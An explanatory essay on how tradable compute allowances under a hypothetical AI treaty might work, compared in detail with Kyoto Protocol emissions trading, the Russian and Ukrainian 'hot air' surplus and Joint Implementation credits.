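# Tradable compute allowances and the Kyoto hot-air surplus

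## What a compute allowance is and how trading would work

A compute allowance is a right to use or install one unit of computing power under a limit shared by a group of countries or firms. "Compute" means the processing power used to train and run AI systems. If a treaty limited the total and gave each country a share, a country that needed less than its share might sell the remainder to one that wanted more. Governments traded greenhouse gas allowances in a similar way under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997. Russia and Ukraine held large surpluses of these allowances after their economies had shrunk.

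As of December 2026, no system exists for states to trade compute allowances. A few authors have proposed tradable permits. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) outlines a scheme in which AI developers would hold the permits. Bornstein and Bedi, in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), want a market to reward efficiency, because the race for scale has pushed academics and smaller companies to the margins and increased environmental harm. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has also proposed a permit scheme. Any account of how governments would trade with one another is mostly inferred from these proposals and from emissions trading.

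### Compute and its units

A treaty could limit either the work that chips do or the chips themselves. Work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. An H100, the Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a standard of comparison, performs about 10^15 of these a second at 16-bit precision. Running at half that speed for a year, it performs roughly 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy about 63 H100s for a year. American export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

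Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons to count compute rather than data or talent. Large-scale AI work is detectable, since it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Compute is excludable, because a supplier can withhold a chip, whereas anyone who gets hold of an algorithm or a trained model can copy it. Compute is also quantifiable, and very few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the lithography machines for them, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) repeats much of this case but warns that excludability also makes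 compute contested, because some countries already restrict exports of key hardware.

All this holds better for large sites than for small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Ownership doesn't show which building a chip is in, and Epoch's separate catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the chips. Satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If the compute needed for a dangerous system falls, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail.

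According to CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a think-tank study, the compute needed to train a model of given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, training the same model would take about 1/22 as much compute after three years, so a fixed cap on FLOP would allow increasingly capable models unless it was revised.

### Why a per-run threshold creates nothing to sell

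Draft treaties on advanced AI often limit the compute used in a single training run. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), prepared with Akash Wasil, would prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24, and require a review of the upper figure at least once a year. The "cap" in the title is a limit on each system separately, not on total compute.

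The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has published a stricter draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would also ban training above 10^24 FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. The agreement would forbid anyone to keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at the speeds given above, would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

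Suppose that under a threshold of this kind, country A trains nothing for a year while country B trains a hundred approved models at 10^23 FLOP each. B's total is 10^25 FLOP, ten times the threshold, but B has broken no rule because the threshold applies to each run separately. A has nothing to sell, because B didn't need anything from A to train its models. A also couldn't sell B the right to a single run of 10^25 FLOP, since the ban on runs of that size applies to everyone, regardless of what other countries do.

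A threshold T requires only that c ≤ T for the compute c of each run. A compute cap with national shares requires that all of a country's covered compute, added together, stay within its share. The cap contains a sum and the threshold does not, and only a sum can leave a remainder. (A treaty could of course have both, in which case no quantity of purchased allowances would make a banned run legal.)

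Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find that two, including MIRI's, would cap chip production. Such a cap is an intermediate case because it limits a total but gives no country anything to sell until somebody divides that total into shares.

### The steps of a trading system

If a treaty capped compute at 100 units a year, the parties would first have to decide which compute counts. Christoph would cover only high-stakes training runs, which a regulator would identify by their compute and by signs of capability. A broader cap would also cover inference, the everyday running of finished models.

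They must also choose the unit carefully, because chips improve. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a think-tank analysis, calculates that 50,000 H100s have the processing power of about 22,000 of Nvidia's later B200 chips, or 13,200 GB300s. A limit fixed in processing power therefore allows fewer chips as they improve, but the same total computing power, although CSIS describes such a limit as shrinking. Under a limit fixed in number of chips, total computing power could grow almost fourfold as owners replaced H100s with GB300s.

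The level of the cap also matters. Regulators issued too many permits in the early years of the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, and the price crashed. According to Christoph, they later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have now fallen by roughly 47%.

Next the parties divide the 100 units, which they could do by population, existing use, equal shares per state, or auction. Christoph favours auctions, with the revenue paying for audit capacity and evaluation in countries that lack them. The choice of method largely determines which countries will later have units to sell. In this example, A and B receive 30 units each and other countries receive the remaining 40.

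A registry opens an account for each government and records who holds which allowances. It does not track how AI chips are used, so the treaty would need a second set of records for the hardware. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips and mandatory reporting of training compute by cloud providers and developers.

Measuring compute use is the hard part. Christoph points out that cloud companies already track use to the GPU-hour (one hour of one chip's time) for billing, but they want complete records, while a government hiding a military project would want to underreport its use. Scher and colleagues therefore start with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips, and hope to replace some of that access with tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips. A cap on installed chips would require less metering, since inspectors could count hardware without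 learning what it had computed.

Suppose the meters show that A is on course to use 12 of its 30 units, while B wants 45. A sells 15 units to B, and the registry transfers them. A would have left these units unused even if it could not have sold them. If A had instead closed data centres to free the same 15 units, the registry entry would be the same.

At the end of the year each government surrenders allowances to match its metered use, and the registry cancels them. The test for each country is

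allocation + purchases − sales ≥ metered use.

Purchases and sales cancel out across all countries, so total use cannot exceed 100 as long as everyone passes. Christoph's scheme also applies a risk weight, a multiplier that makes riskier users surrender more allowances for each unit of compute. Independent evaluators would inform the weight, and a developer with strong safeguards would get a lower one. At a weight of 0.5, ten allowances cover twenty units, so a cap on weighted compute no longer fixes the total amount of compute used.

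A cap on installed chips would work slightly differently. Because chips last longer than a year, a country would need enough allowances at all times to cover the chips it has. A country that bought allowances for only one year would have to switch off the extra chips, export them or obtain new allowances for them when the year ended.

Christoph proposes random audits and escalating penalties, so that complying costs less than cheating. This suits a regulator overseeing companies, but nobody can fine a government in quite the same way. A treaty would probably have to rely on deductions from a country's next allocation, trade sanctions or a halt to chip deliveries. Carbon markets have no real equivalent to halting chip deliveries. The threat would deter countries that import their chips much more than a country that makes its own.

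### Four things a country might sell

A country with spare allowances has other ways to earn money from them. The table assumes a treaty that counts compute in the country where the chips are located.

| What the country sells | Where the chips run | Whose allowances cover the use | What the buyer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The allowance | Buyer's country | The buyer's, after the transfer | Its own chips and what they do |
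| The chips | Buyer's country | The buyer's; the seller keeps its own | The hardware, but no new right to run it |
| Remote access to the chips | Seller's country | The seller's | The workload, but not the machines |
| Finished AI services | Seller's country | The seller's | Its requests and the use it makes of the answers |

Remote access, which usually means renting chips through a cloud provider, comes closest to a sale of allowances. A foreign developer gets compute and the host country uses its spare allowances, although no allowance changes hands. A treaty that banned trading but didn't cover renting would still allow this. The parties could prevent it by counting rented compute against the allowance of the customer's country, but someone would then have to establish who the customer really is.

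Policymakers already treat these transactions as separable. In commentary on MIRI's draft treaty, *AI Chip Production Monitoring* (If Anyone Builds It) first discusses countries outside the treaty renting chips located in treaty countries, where monitoring would continue. It then raises the possibility of banning those outside countries from renting chips or from using AI models over the internet. The US export-control agency, BIS (2026), has also introduced a rule on remote access alongside its controls on shipping chips.

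### The country caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

The nearest real example of national compute limits is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025. It was a unilateral export control, not a treaty. BIS sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could import advanced chips more or less freely. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect a refusal. The middle group was everyone else, more than 120 countries according to the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026).

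Every country in the middle group had the same ceiling, which the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) set at 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027, or 49,901 H100s by CSIS's conversion. BIS could raise the ceiling by up to 100% for a government that gave Washington assurances, and would refuse licences beyond that. Running at half their peak speed, 49,901 H100s perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP a year, some 800 times the largest single run that the MIRI draft would permit. A national cap and a limit on single runs can therefore differ greatly in strictness, and either can be the stricter one.

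The uniform ceiling gave India and Yemen the same allocation. In theory, such a division creates both sellers and buyers. Yemen seems very unlikely to use its full allocation by 2027. Projections cited by CSIS put Malaysia's data centre capacity at about 3.5 gigawatts by then, with nearly half of it suited to the most advanced Nvidia chips. At Koopmanschap and Barten's rough rate of 10,000 H100s per 10 megawatts, that portion could hold well over a million H100s.

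But much of Malaysia's demand might have escaped the ceiling. A single buyer could import about 1,700 H100s a year outside it. More importantly, BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips for "validated end users", companies vetted by the US government, did not count towards the host country's ceiling. One class of vetted company could build up to 5,064 million TPP in a single country by 2027, more than six times the country's own allocation.

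The provisions on country allocations did not let a country pass its unused quota to another. BIS added up the licences for each destination and would stop approving them once the total reached the ceiling. The destination's government held no account and owned nothing it could transfer, because its "allocation" was only a limit in American licensing policy. The closest thing to a transfer was between firms, and it applied only to the small purchases outside the ceiling. An owner with headquarters in an allied country could count its chips against the limit of the company that would operate them. The rule also regulated the use of chips separately from the chips themselves. Vetted companies could rent out chips for inference and sell access to models, but training the most advanced models for customers from outside the allied group required permission.

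The caps never came into operation. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule was still legally in effect a year later, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by GAO, the congressional audit office. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026. Gayed lists the country quotas among the parts that BIS removed.

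## How the Kyoto Protocol gave post-Soviet states a surplus to sell

Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, the Kyoto Protocol gave governments allowances they could sell. It set emissions targets for 38 industrialised countries, listed in its Annex B. Together these countries were to cut their average annual greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels over the first commitment period, 2008 to 2012. Each country received its target as a stock of assigned amount units (AAUs). One AAU permitted a country to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an amount of another greenhouse gas with the same warming effect.

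A country's stock followed from a short formula:

AAUs = 5 × emissions in the base year × target as a share of that year.

*Carry-over of AAUs from CP1 to CP2* (2012), a briefing by the carbon market analysis firm Point Carbon, gives the example of a country that emitted 100,000 tonnes in 1990 and accepted a 10% cut. It received 5 × 90,000 = 450,000 AAUs. This allocation did not depend on how the country's emissions changed between 1990 and the 1997 negotiations, a period in which emissions in the former communist states fell sharply.

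### A 1990 baseline after the collapse

Factories across Russia, Ukraine and Central Europe shut down after the end of communism, and emissions fell. *The Phantom Menace* (2012), a policy brief by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, reports that Russia's emissions fell from 3.32 billion tonnes in 1990 to 2.24 billion in 2008, Ukraine's from 0.92 to 0.43 billion, and Poland's from 0.56 to 0.40 billion. Most of the decline came before the protocol existed. *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* (Morel and Shishlov, 2014) calculates that between the base year and 1997, the former communist countries with targets reduced their annual emissions by 2.22 billion tonnes, while the other participants reduced theirs by 0.08 billion.

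The targets took little account of this. Russia and Ukraine only had to keep their emissions at the 1990 level, while the European Union accepted a cut of 8%, the United States 7% and Japan 6%. Central European governments agreed to cuts of 5 to 8%, but the rules let countries in transition choose a base year other than 1990. *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations* (Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor, 2001) reports that Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania chose earlier years, when their carbon dioxide emissions had been 15 to 17% higher than in 1990. This changed Eastern Europe's combined target from a 7% cut to permission to emit 3.3% more than in 1990.

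For Russia, the formula gives 5 × 3.32, or 16.6 billion AAUs. Five years of emissions at the 2008 rate would use 11.2 billion, leaving a surplus of 5.4 billion. Negotiators would have had to set Russia's target about a third below its 1990 emissions to eliminate the surplus at that rate, and Ukraine's more than half below.

Accounts differ on whether the negotiators made a mistake. Climate Action Network's *Time to Get Rid of All That Hot Air* (2010), from a campaigners' newsletter, blames an erroneous forecast of emissions in Russia and Eastern Europe. Carbon Market Watch says the negotiators knew they were creating a surplus. Aldrich and Koerner (2012), in *Unveiling Assigned Amount Unit (AAU) Trades*, write that Russia based its decision to ratify on the 1990 base year.

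In 1997 people knew that the former communist countries had surplus emission allowances, but many did not expect the surplus to last. Grubb, in *The Kyoto-Marrakech System*, recalls that for two or three years after Kyoto, economists usually assumed that these countries' emissions would rise sharply as their economies recovered. The economies did recover, mostly through more efficient use of energy, and emissions in most of these countries stayed roughly flat. Victor and colleagues used six scenarios to estimate Russia and Ukraine's surplus for 2008 to 2012. Converted from carbon to carbon dioxide, their estimates range from 44 million to 4.1 billion tonnes. Point Carbon later put the two countries' surplus at 8.5 billion tonnes, about twice the highest of those estimates. Part of the gap exists because Victor and colleagues counted only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, which made up 79%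 of Russia's greenhouse gas emissions in 1990.

The lenient targets also resulted from bargaining. Woerdman (2005) notes in *Hot Air Trading under the Kyoto Protocol* that some economists regard the surplus as a payment for joining.

### The expected buyer leaves

Article 17 of the protocol allowed an Annex B country that emitted more than its target to buy AAUs from one that emitted less. A seller needed a national system for measuring emissions and a registry to hold its units. It also had to keep a reserve equal to 90% of its allocation or five times its latest annual emissions, whichever was smaller. The reserve stopped governments from selling units they would need themselves, but it didn't limit sales of a surplus. Five times Russia's 2009 emissions was about 10.7 billion tonnes, so Russia could have sold the rest of its allocation, almost 6 billion AAUs.

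The negotiators expected the United States to be the main buyer. According to Woerdman, the American government was at first willing only to stabilise its emissions, but it accepted a cut because the protocol would let it buy cheap allowances from Russia and Ukraine. Grubb's comparison of emissions with targets shows that the American excess roughly matched those two countries' combined surplus. In 2000 the United States emitted about 1.1 billion tonnes of industrial carbon dioxide more than its yearly allocation, while Russia was about 0.9 billion tonnes below its allocation and Ukraine almost 0.4 billion. The European Union exceeded its allocation by less than 0.3 billion tonnes and Canada by about 0.15 billion.

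In 2001 the United States withdrew from the protocol, which removed the largest source of demand for allowances but left the supply unchanged. The imbalance widened that year when Russia revised its official energy forecasts, greatly increasing its projected surplus, and when the Marrakesh Accords, the protocol's detailed rulebook, let countries claim extra allowances for carbon absorbed by managed forests. After these changes, Grubb expected supply to exceed demand by 1.8 to 9.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the five years.

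The American exit also made Russia's ratification essential. To take effect, the protocol needed ratification by countries responsible for 55% of the industrialised world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, and without the United States, it needed Russia to reach that figure. Russia ratified in 2004, and the protocol took effect on 16 February 2005.

Demand shrank again during the financial crisis, when annual emissions in the developed countries fell by 1.5 billion tonnes between 2007 and 2009. It shrank further when Canada announced its withdrawal in late 2011. Morel and Shishlov calculate that Canada was 728 million units short for the whole period, and according to its registry it had bought fewer than half a million.

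Most of the surplus would have existed even if the United States and Canada had taken part, though its owners would then have had a buyer. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, used the final emissions data and found that the participating countries beat their combined target by an average of 2.4 billion tonnes a year. Including the United States and Canada at their actual emissions would have reduced the margin to about 1.4 billion.

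### Collapse, restructuring and policy

Critics of the allocation called the surplus "hot air" because it did not represent any cut below what the countries would have emitted anyway. Woerdman defines a country as having hot air when its emission ceiling is higher than what it would emit without one (its business-as-usual emissions). The country can then sell allowances without reducing its emissions.

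Nobody can observe business-as-usual emissions directly, so Morel and Shishlov count as hot air all the reductions the former communist countries had made between the base year and 1997. Those reductions could not have been made to comply with the treaty, because it did not yet exist. This gives the 2.22 billion tonnes a year given above, or about 11 billion for the whole period.

This method separates the changes before Kyoto from those after it, but it doesn't isolate the effect of falling output. Morel and Shishlov's figures for industry in these countries help to do that, although they run to 2010. Between 1990 and 2010, industrial value added fell by 14.9%, emissions per unit of value added fell by 35.7%, and direct industrial emissions fell by 45.3%. Roughly 70% of the reduction in industrial emissions came from lower emissions per unit of value added, and the rest came from the fall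 in value added. "Economic collapse" is shorthand for both changes. When a government stops supporting its most wasteful steelworks and it closes, output drops and the average plant becomes cleaner.

Cleaner production is not proof of climate policy either. Morel and Shishlov cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better equipment, different fuels or a shift towards industries that use less energy. Victor and colleagues mention that the recovering economies relied more on natural gas and less on coal than American government forecasters had expected.

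The effect of climate policy after 1997 is harder to determine. In the final data, hot air accounts for 2.2 billion tonnes a year of a total margin of 2.4 billion. The remaining 0.2 billion is not an estimate of what policy achieved, because emissions might have risen without any policy. Shishlov and colleagues say that they did not quantify the effect of domestic policies. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that the surplus would have been very large even if no former communist government had adopted any climate policy.

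### Size and owners

Point Carbon's briefing has the fullest breakdown by country. It is a projection from September 2012, a few months before the period ended.

| Holder | Projected surplus (billion AAUs) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5.87 | 45% |
| Ukraine | 2.59 | 20% |
| Poland | 0.75 | 6% |
| Romania | 0.67 | 5% |
| Bulgaria | 0.32 | 2% |
| Hungary | 0.20 | 2% |
| Other former communist states | 0.44 | 3% |
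| Western Europe, Japan, Australia and New Zealand | 2.29 | 17% |
| Total | 13.14 | 100% |

The last group includes Japan, with 430 million AAUs, although Japan emitted more than its target allowed. Point Carbon was estimating what each country would have left after trading, so any allowances and project credits a country had bought raised its total. For EU members, the figures also include about 1.5 billion allowances that companies had not used in the EU's own carbon market, each of which had a matching AAU in a government registry. The total of 13 billion spare units therefore includes some that were never hot air.

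Other published totals measure different things. Climate Action Network published its figure of 7 to 11 billion in December 2010, two years before the period ended, and did not show how it was calculated. Aldrich and Koerner found estimates of 8 to 13 billion in the literature. Carbon Market Watch reprints a projection of 13.2 billion by den Elzen and colleagues. This is almost exactly Point Carbon's total, but the match is partly a coincidence because the two divide the surplus differently. Den Elzen's projection assigns all of it to Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Central Europe, including 7.3 billion to Russia, whereas Point Carbon assigns 1.4 billion less to Russia and more than 2 billion to countries outside the former communist group.

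The total in the final data is about 12 billion tonnes, or five years at the 2.4 billion tonnes a year reported by Shishlov and colleagues. It is the difference between emissions and targets, excluding trading.

Figures for carry-over, the saving of unused allowances for a later period, are lower because they exclude countries that could not use them later. Russia, Japan and New Zealand declined targets for the second period, 2013 to 2020. Point Carbon's total falls to 7.3 billion without Russia, and Morel and Shishlov estimate that countries could carry over up to 7 billion. Countries could use even less than that because governments meeting in Doha in 2012 limited the use of carried-over allowances.

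### Who bought AAUs

Governments sold each other very little of the surplus. Point Carbon counted 56 deals for 314 million AAUs from 2008 to September 2012, or about 2% of its estimate of the surplus.

Japan was by far the largest buyer. By the end of 2013 it had bought 226 million AAUs, many of them from the Czech Republic, Ukraine and Estonia. Spain, Austria, Luxembourg and Ireland also bought some. Most of these purchases came with a Green Investment Scheme, a promise by the seller's government to spend the money on environmental projects.

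Post-Soviet states differed widely in how much of their surplus they sold. Estonia sold 72.6 million AAUs in 21 deals. Point Carbon projected that it would have about 40 million left, so it seems to have sold well over half of its surplus. Ukraine sold about 47 million through its investment scheme, under 2% of its surplus. Russia, which had the most to sell, had sold none by early 2012, according to Aldrich and Koerner.

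Their study also shows how uncertain the early figures were. Governments usually kept the terms of their deals confidential, and the UN's public log recorded only transfers between countries. In September 2010 a widely used list, compiled with UN backing, showed 470 million AAUs sold. The total fell to 190 million after the compilers removed double-counted deals and two sales to private intermediaries, of 100 million and 50 million AAUs, that Ukraine had cancelled. Ukraine had become worried about secrecy and resale after Slovakia sold 15 million AAUs to a newly created company, which resold them at a profit. From then on Ukraine would sell only to governments.

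A second flow of AAUs was larger and had little to do with Kyoto. Whenever a company in one EU country sold an EU allowance to a company in another, a matching AAU moved between the two governments' accounts. Morel and Shishlov put the Eastern European sellers' net exports at 800 million AAUs and attribute most of them to this company trade. The same countries exported another 630 million units as project credits. Counting all flows, only about a tenth of the surplus left the countries that held it.

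### Whether buyers needed the surplus to comply

All 36 countries that took part in the whole first period met their targets once trading was included. Shishlov and colleagues found that only nine of them had emitted more than their targets allowed and so needed units from elsewhere. (The provisional data of 2014 had shown eight.)

As a group, the countries did not need the hot air to meet their combined target. Without those 2.2 billion tonnes a year, their emissions would still have been about 0.2 billion tonnes below the combined allocation. An earlier calculation by Morel and Shishlov left the group 32 million tonnes short before counting forests, a gap the forest rules alone would have covered. Both calculations use actual emissions, but governments facing a tighter total might have made more effort to cut emissions, or might have refused the targets.

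Whether a single country needed Eastern Europe's surplus depends on what alternatives it had. The protocol's Clean Development Mechanism issued credits for projects in developing countries and supplied about 0.3 billion tonnes a year. The fifteen older members of the European Union had also pooled their targets. The pool as a whole was under its limit without buying anything, so Luxembourg or Italy could rely on the others. Japan had no such partners. It held 150 million Clean Development Mechanism credits at the end of 2013, well short of the number of AAUs it had bought. The mechanism had issued 1.4 billion credits, but companies in the EU market had taken a large share of them. Japan could probably have complied without the surplus by outbidding those companies, at a higher cost.

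Morel and Shishlov estimate that if the United States and Canada had taken part and there had been no hot air, the group would have been short by about 1.2 billion tonnes a year, far more than the Clean Development Mechanism could supply. With both countries taking part, the surplus that Russia and Ukraine received would have been useful for compliance. It became largely redundant when the United States, which had planned to buy it, left.

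### How Joint Implementation turned surplus into credits

Russia and Ukraine found a better way to sell their surplus through Joint Implementation (JI), the Kyoto mechanism for projects in countries that had targets of their own. If a company repaired leaking gas pipes, for instance, the host government would issue one emission reduction unit (ERU) for every tonne of emissions the repair had supposedly prevented. The government had to cancel one assigned amount unit (AAU) for each ERU it issued. Companies in the EU carbon market could meet their obligations with ERUs but not AAUs, so converting AAUs into ERUs opened that market to the surplus.

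The requirement to cancel an AAU for each ERU should have deterred governments from issuing ERUs for projects that would have gone ahead anyway, but it works only if they have no spare AAUs. Suppose a government issues a million ERUs for such a project. If it has no spare AAUs, it must cut emissions elsewhere or buy replacements for the million it cancelled, which offsets the extra million tonnes that the ERUs let their buyer emit. If it has billions of spare AAUs, it loses nothing by cancelling a million that it would never have used, and global emissions rise by the buyer's extra million tonnes.

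In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, a study for the Stockholm Environment Institute, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) examined how often this happened. Governments had issued almost 872 million ERUs by March 2015, about a third of all Kyoto project credits. The researchers drew a random sample of 60 projects that reflected the mix of host countries, project types and sizes. They asked whether each project was "additional", meaning it would not have happened without the credits. They read the public documents to see when the work had begun, whether it would have paid for itself, what obstacles it had faced and whether such projects were already common. They rated each project's claim to be additional as plausible, questionable or not plausible.

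The researchers judged the claims not plausible for 43% of the 60 projects sampled, which had issued 73% of the sample's credits. Another 12% of the credits came from projects with questionable claims. The sample is small, and the researchers acknowledge that they relied on their own judgement and limited information to rate the projects. Their separate review of the six largest project types, which covered 84% of all credits, supports this result, finding that only one type, the removal of nitrous oxide at nitric acid plants, had high environmental integrity overall.

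The weak claims included those from the biggest category, projects to prevent fires in heaps of coal waste, which were all in Ukraine and earned 26% of the credits. Most of these projects extracted the leftover coal so that the heap could not ignite. Almost all were registered in 2012, at least four years after the work had started, so the prospect of credits can hardly have prompted it. The claims also implied that the projects had together produced about 30% of all Ukrainian coal, which the researchers call highly unrealistic.

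Nobody outside the host country had to check such claims. Under JI's Track 2, a UN committee reviewed projects, but under Track 1 the host government largely wrote its own rules and approved its own credits. Governments issued 97% of ERUs under Track 1. They relied on private auditors, but the project developers chose and paid these auditors, and the UN committee monitored only their Track 2 work.

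Russia and Ukraine had both weak oversight and surplus AAUs, so it is hard to say how much damage each factor did. For projects at nitric acid plants, governments had to decide how much nitrous oxide a plant would have released without the project. According to Morel and Shishlov, France, which had few AAUs to spare, set this baseline strictly, while Ukraine used the most lenient one possible. That fits the idea that a surplus removed the penalty for issuing bad credits. But some governments with a surplus still issued mostly good ones. Poland held the third-largest surplus, and Kollmuss and colleagues rated the integrity of 70% of its credits as high, compared with 97% in Germany. They had significant concerns about more than 80% of the credits from Russia and Ukraine.

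Much of the issuing came late. Russia registered its first projects only in 2010, then dropped its limits on applications in late 2011 and issued credits much faster as the end of the period approached. Morel and Shishlov link the rush, which also occurred in Ukraine, to falling prices and the deadline. BusinessGreen's *Kyoto protocol's carbon credit scheme 'increased emissions by 600m tonnes'*, a reprint of a Guardian report, cites an unnamed UN official who blamed a mix of crime and retaliation against the EU, which was about to exclude some industrial gas credits. The official said the sellers also resented losing the United States as a buyer. The deadline would be enough to explain the timing, and the claim about motives rests on one anonymous source.

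Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that JI may have made global emissions about 600 million tonnes higher than if countries had met their targets at home. About three-quarters of the 872 million credits probably represented no additional reduction, and about 95% of all credits came from countries with a significant AAU surplus. Multiplying these three numbers gives roughly 620 million.

The estimate depends on the accuracy of the ratings behind it, and it assumes that each weak credit eventually allowed somebody to emit another tonne. Companies had used more than 560 million ERUs in the EU carbon market by April 2015, and the researchers infer from this that JI may have undermined the EU's target by about 400 million tonnes. But that market already had about 1.5 billion unused allowances at the end of 2012, which companies could save for later years, so some of the extra emissions had probably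 not yet happened when the first commitment period ended.

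## The case for letting countries sell unused compute

The Kyoto negotiators allowed trade because they expected it to make the targets cheaper to meet, and some governments would not have accepted their targets without it. Campaigners for poorer countries favoured tradable allowances because a country with low emissions could then charge others for using its share. Nobody has yet made the full case for trade in compute between states, so most of what follows applies the climate arguments to it.

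### Moving compute to where it is worth most

In 1972 the American economist W. David Montgomery gave the standard proof that trading lets a group of polluters meet a fixed limit on emissions at the lowest total cost. In his model, the polluters hold licences that they can trade at a single price. A polluter that can cut emissions for less than the price does so and sells its spare licences, while one whose cuts would cost more buys licences instead. Trade stops when one more unit of emissions is worth the same to every polluter, because no further swap can then lower the total cost.

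The gains from trading compute depend on how much each country values another unit. Suppose countries A and B hold 30 units each, and this time A is the buyer. For A, the value of another unit is 100 minus the number it already uses. For B, it is 40 minus that number. If they can't trade, each uses all 30 of its units. A's last unit is then worth 70 and B's is worth 10, so both gain if B sells a unit to A at any price between 10 and 70. As A buys more, each further unit is worth less to A, and the units B still has are worth more to B. The two values are equal, at 40, when A uses 60 units and B uses none.

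At a price of 40 per unit, A pays B 1,200 for the 30 units, which are worth 1,650 to A and 750 to B. Each gains 450, and total use is still 60.

B would have used all its units, so none of them was strictly unused. If B instead sells units it would have left idle, it gives up nothing, so the gain from the sale is larger. But A's extra use then adds to total compute use instead of replacing B's.

Real countries would value compute differently because some have cheap electricity, large data centres and AI companies, and others have none of these. Countries could get some of the gain without trading allowances, since A's companies could rent chips in B.

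Before Kyoto took effect, economists estimated how much countries would save by trading emission allowances. Grubb reviews models from Stanford's Energy Modeling Forum in which the last tonne of carbon cut could cost several hundred dollars without trading, compared with around $100 if the industrialised countries traded freely among themselves. The models' figures varied widely and left out forests and every gas except carbon dioxide, but the models generally found that wider trading lowered the cost.

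### Whether it matters who gets the allowances first

Montgomery's work also supports the claim that the final use of permits does not depend on who first receives them. In the example, A would have used all 60 units if it had received them, and would have bought all 60 for 2,400 if B had received them. A uses all 60 in every case, and only the payment changes. Negotiators could therefore divide the allowances on moral or political grounds without wasting any compute. The economists Abrell and Rausch similarly treat the rules on revenue and transfers as a separate system from the exchange of allowances.

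In 2011, Robert Hahn and Robert Stavins found support for this "independence property" in some permit markets but not in others. The property can fail when trading is costly, when one trader is large enough to move the price, when future allocations depend on present behaviour, or when traders are not trying to minimise their costs.

The example illustrates the first two failures. If each transfer costs 20 per unit, perhaps because inspectors have to check the chips, A buys only 20 units and ends up using 50. If A had received all 60 at the start, it would have used 60. Suppose instead that transfers are free but B can set the price. B does best by selling 20 units at 50 instead of 30 at 40. B's gain rises from 450 to 600, A's falls from 450 to 200, and their combined gain falls by 100.

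Grubb expected Russia and Ukraine to behave like B and hold back allowances to raise the price, although he thought their market power was limited. He also expected buyers to choose sellers for political reasons, with the European Union favouring countries about to join it and Japan wary of relying on Russia. Each Kyoto unit had an identifier that showed its origin, so a government could accept some units and refuse others. Grubb predicted prices of perhaps under £5 a tonne for allowances sold between governments and up to £25 for credits from renewable energy projects. With prices that far apart, trade does not equalise values in the way Montgomery's proof requires.

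Governments would probably be more selective about selling compute than emissions permits. In Montgomery's model, a polluter's costs depend only on its own emissions, but a government may care a great deal about how much compute a rival has. It might refuse to sell to that rival even for more than the compute is worth for its own use.

### Payment by right

In 1991 Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, published *Global Warming in an Unequal World*. They argued that the oceans and forests that absorb greenhouse gases are a common inheritance, so each country's share of permissible emissions should follow its population. India emitted less than its share on this basis. A rich country that wanted to emit more than its share would have to pay countries like India for their unused shares. Grubb had made a related proposal in 1989, but counted only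 adults, so that no government would gain allowances from a higher birth rate.

If countries could trade compute allowances, poorer countries could earn money by selling theirs to richer ones. A buyer that stopped paying would also have to stop using the allowances, whereas a donor can cut its aid budget whenever it likes. If a treaty divided 100 units of compute by population, India and China would each receive about 17 or 18, and the United States about 4. American companies would have to buy most of their allowances from abroad.

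The argument has to be changed before it applies to compute. Nobody made the atmosphere, and its capacity to absorb carbon is limited with or without a treaty, whereas companies make chips and most countries have no part in making them. A claim to a fair share of compute would need another basis, and the best one is probably the cap itself. The allowance compensates a country that signs the treaty for giving up its freedom to build as much compute as it can afford, including in later decades when it may be much richer.

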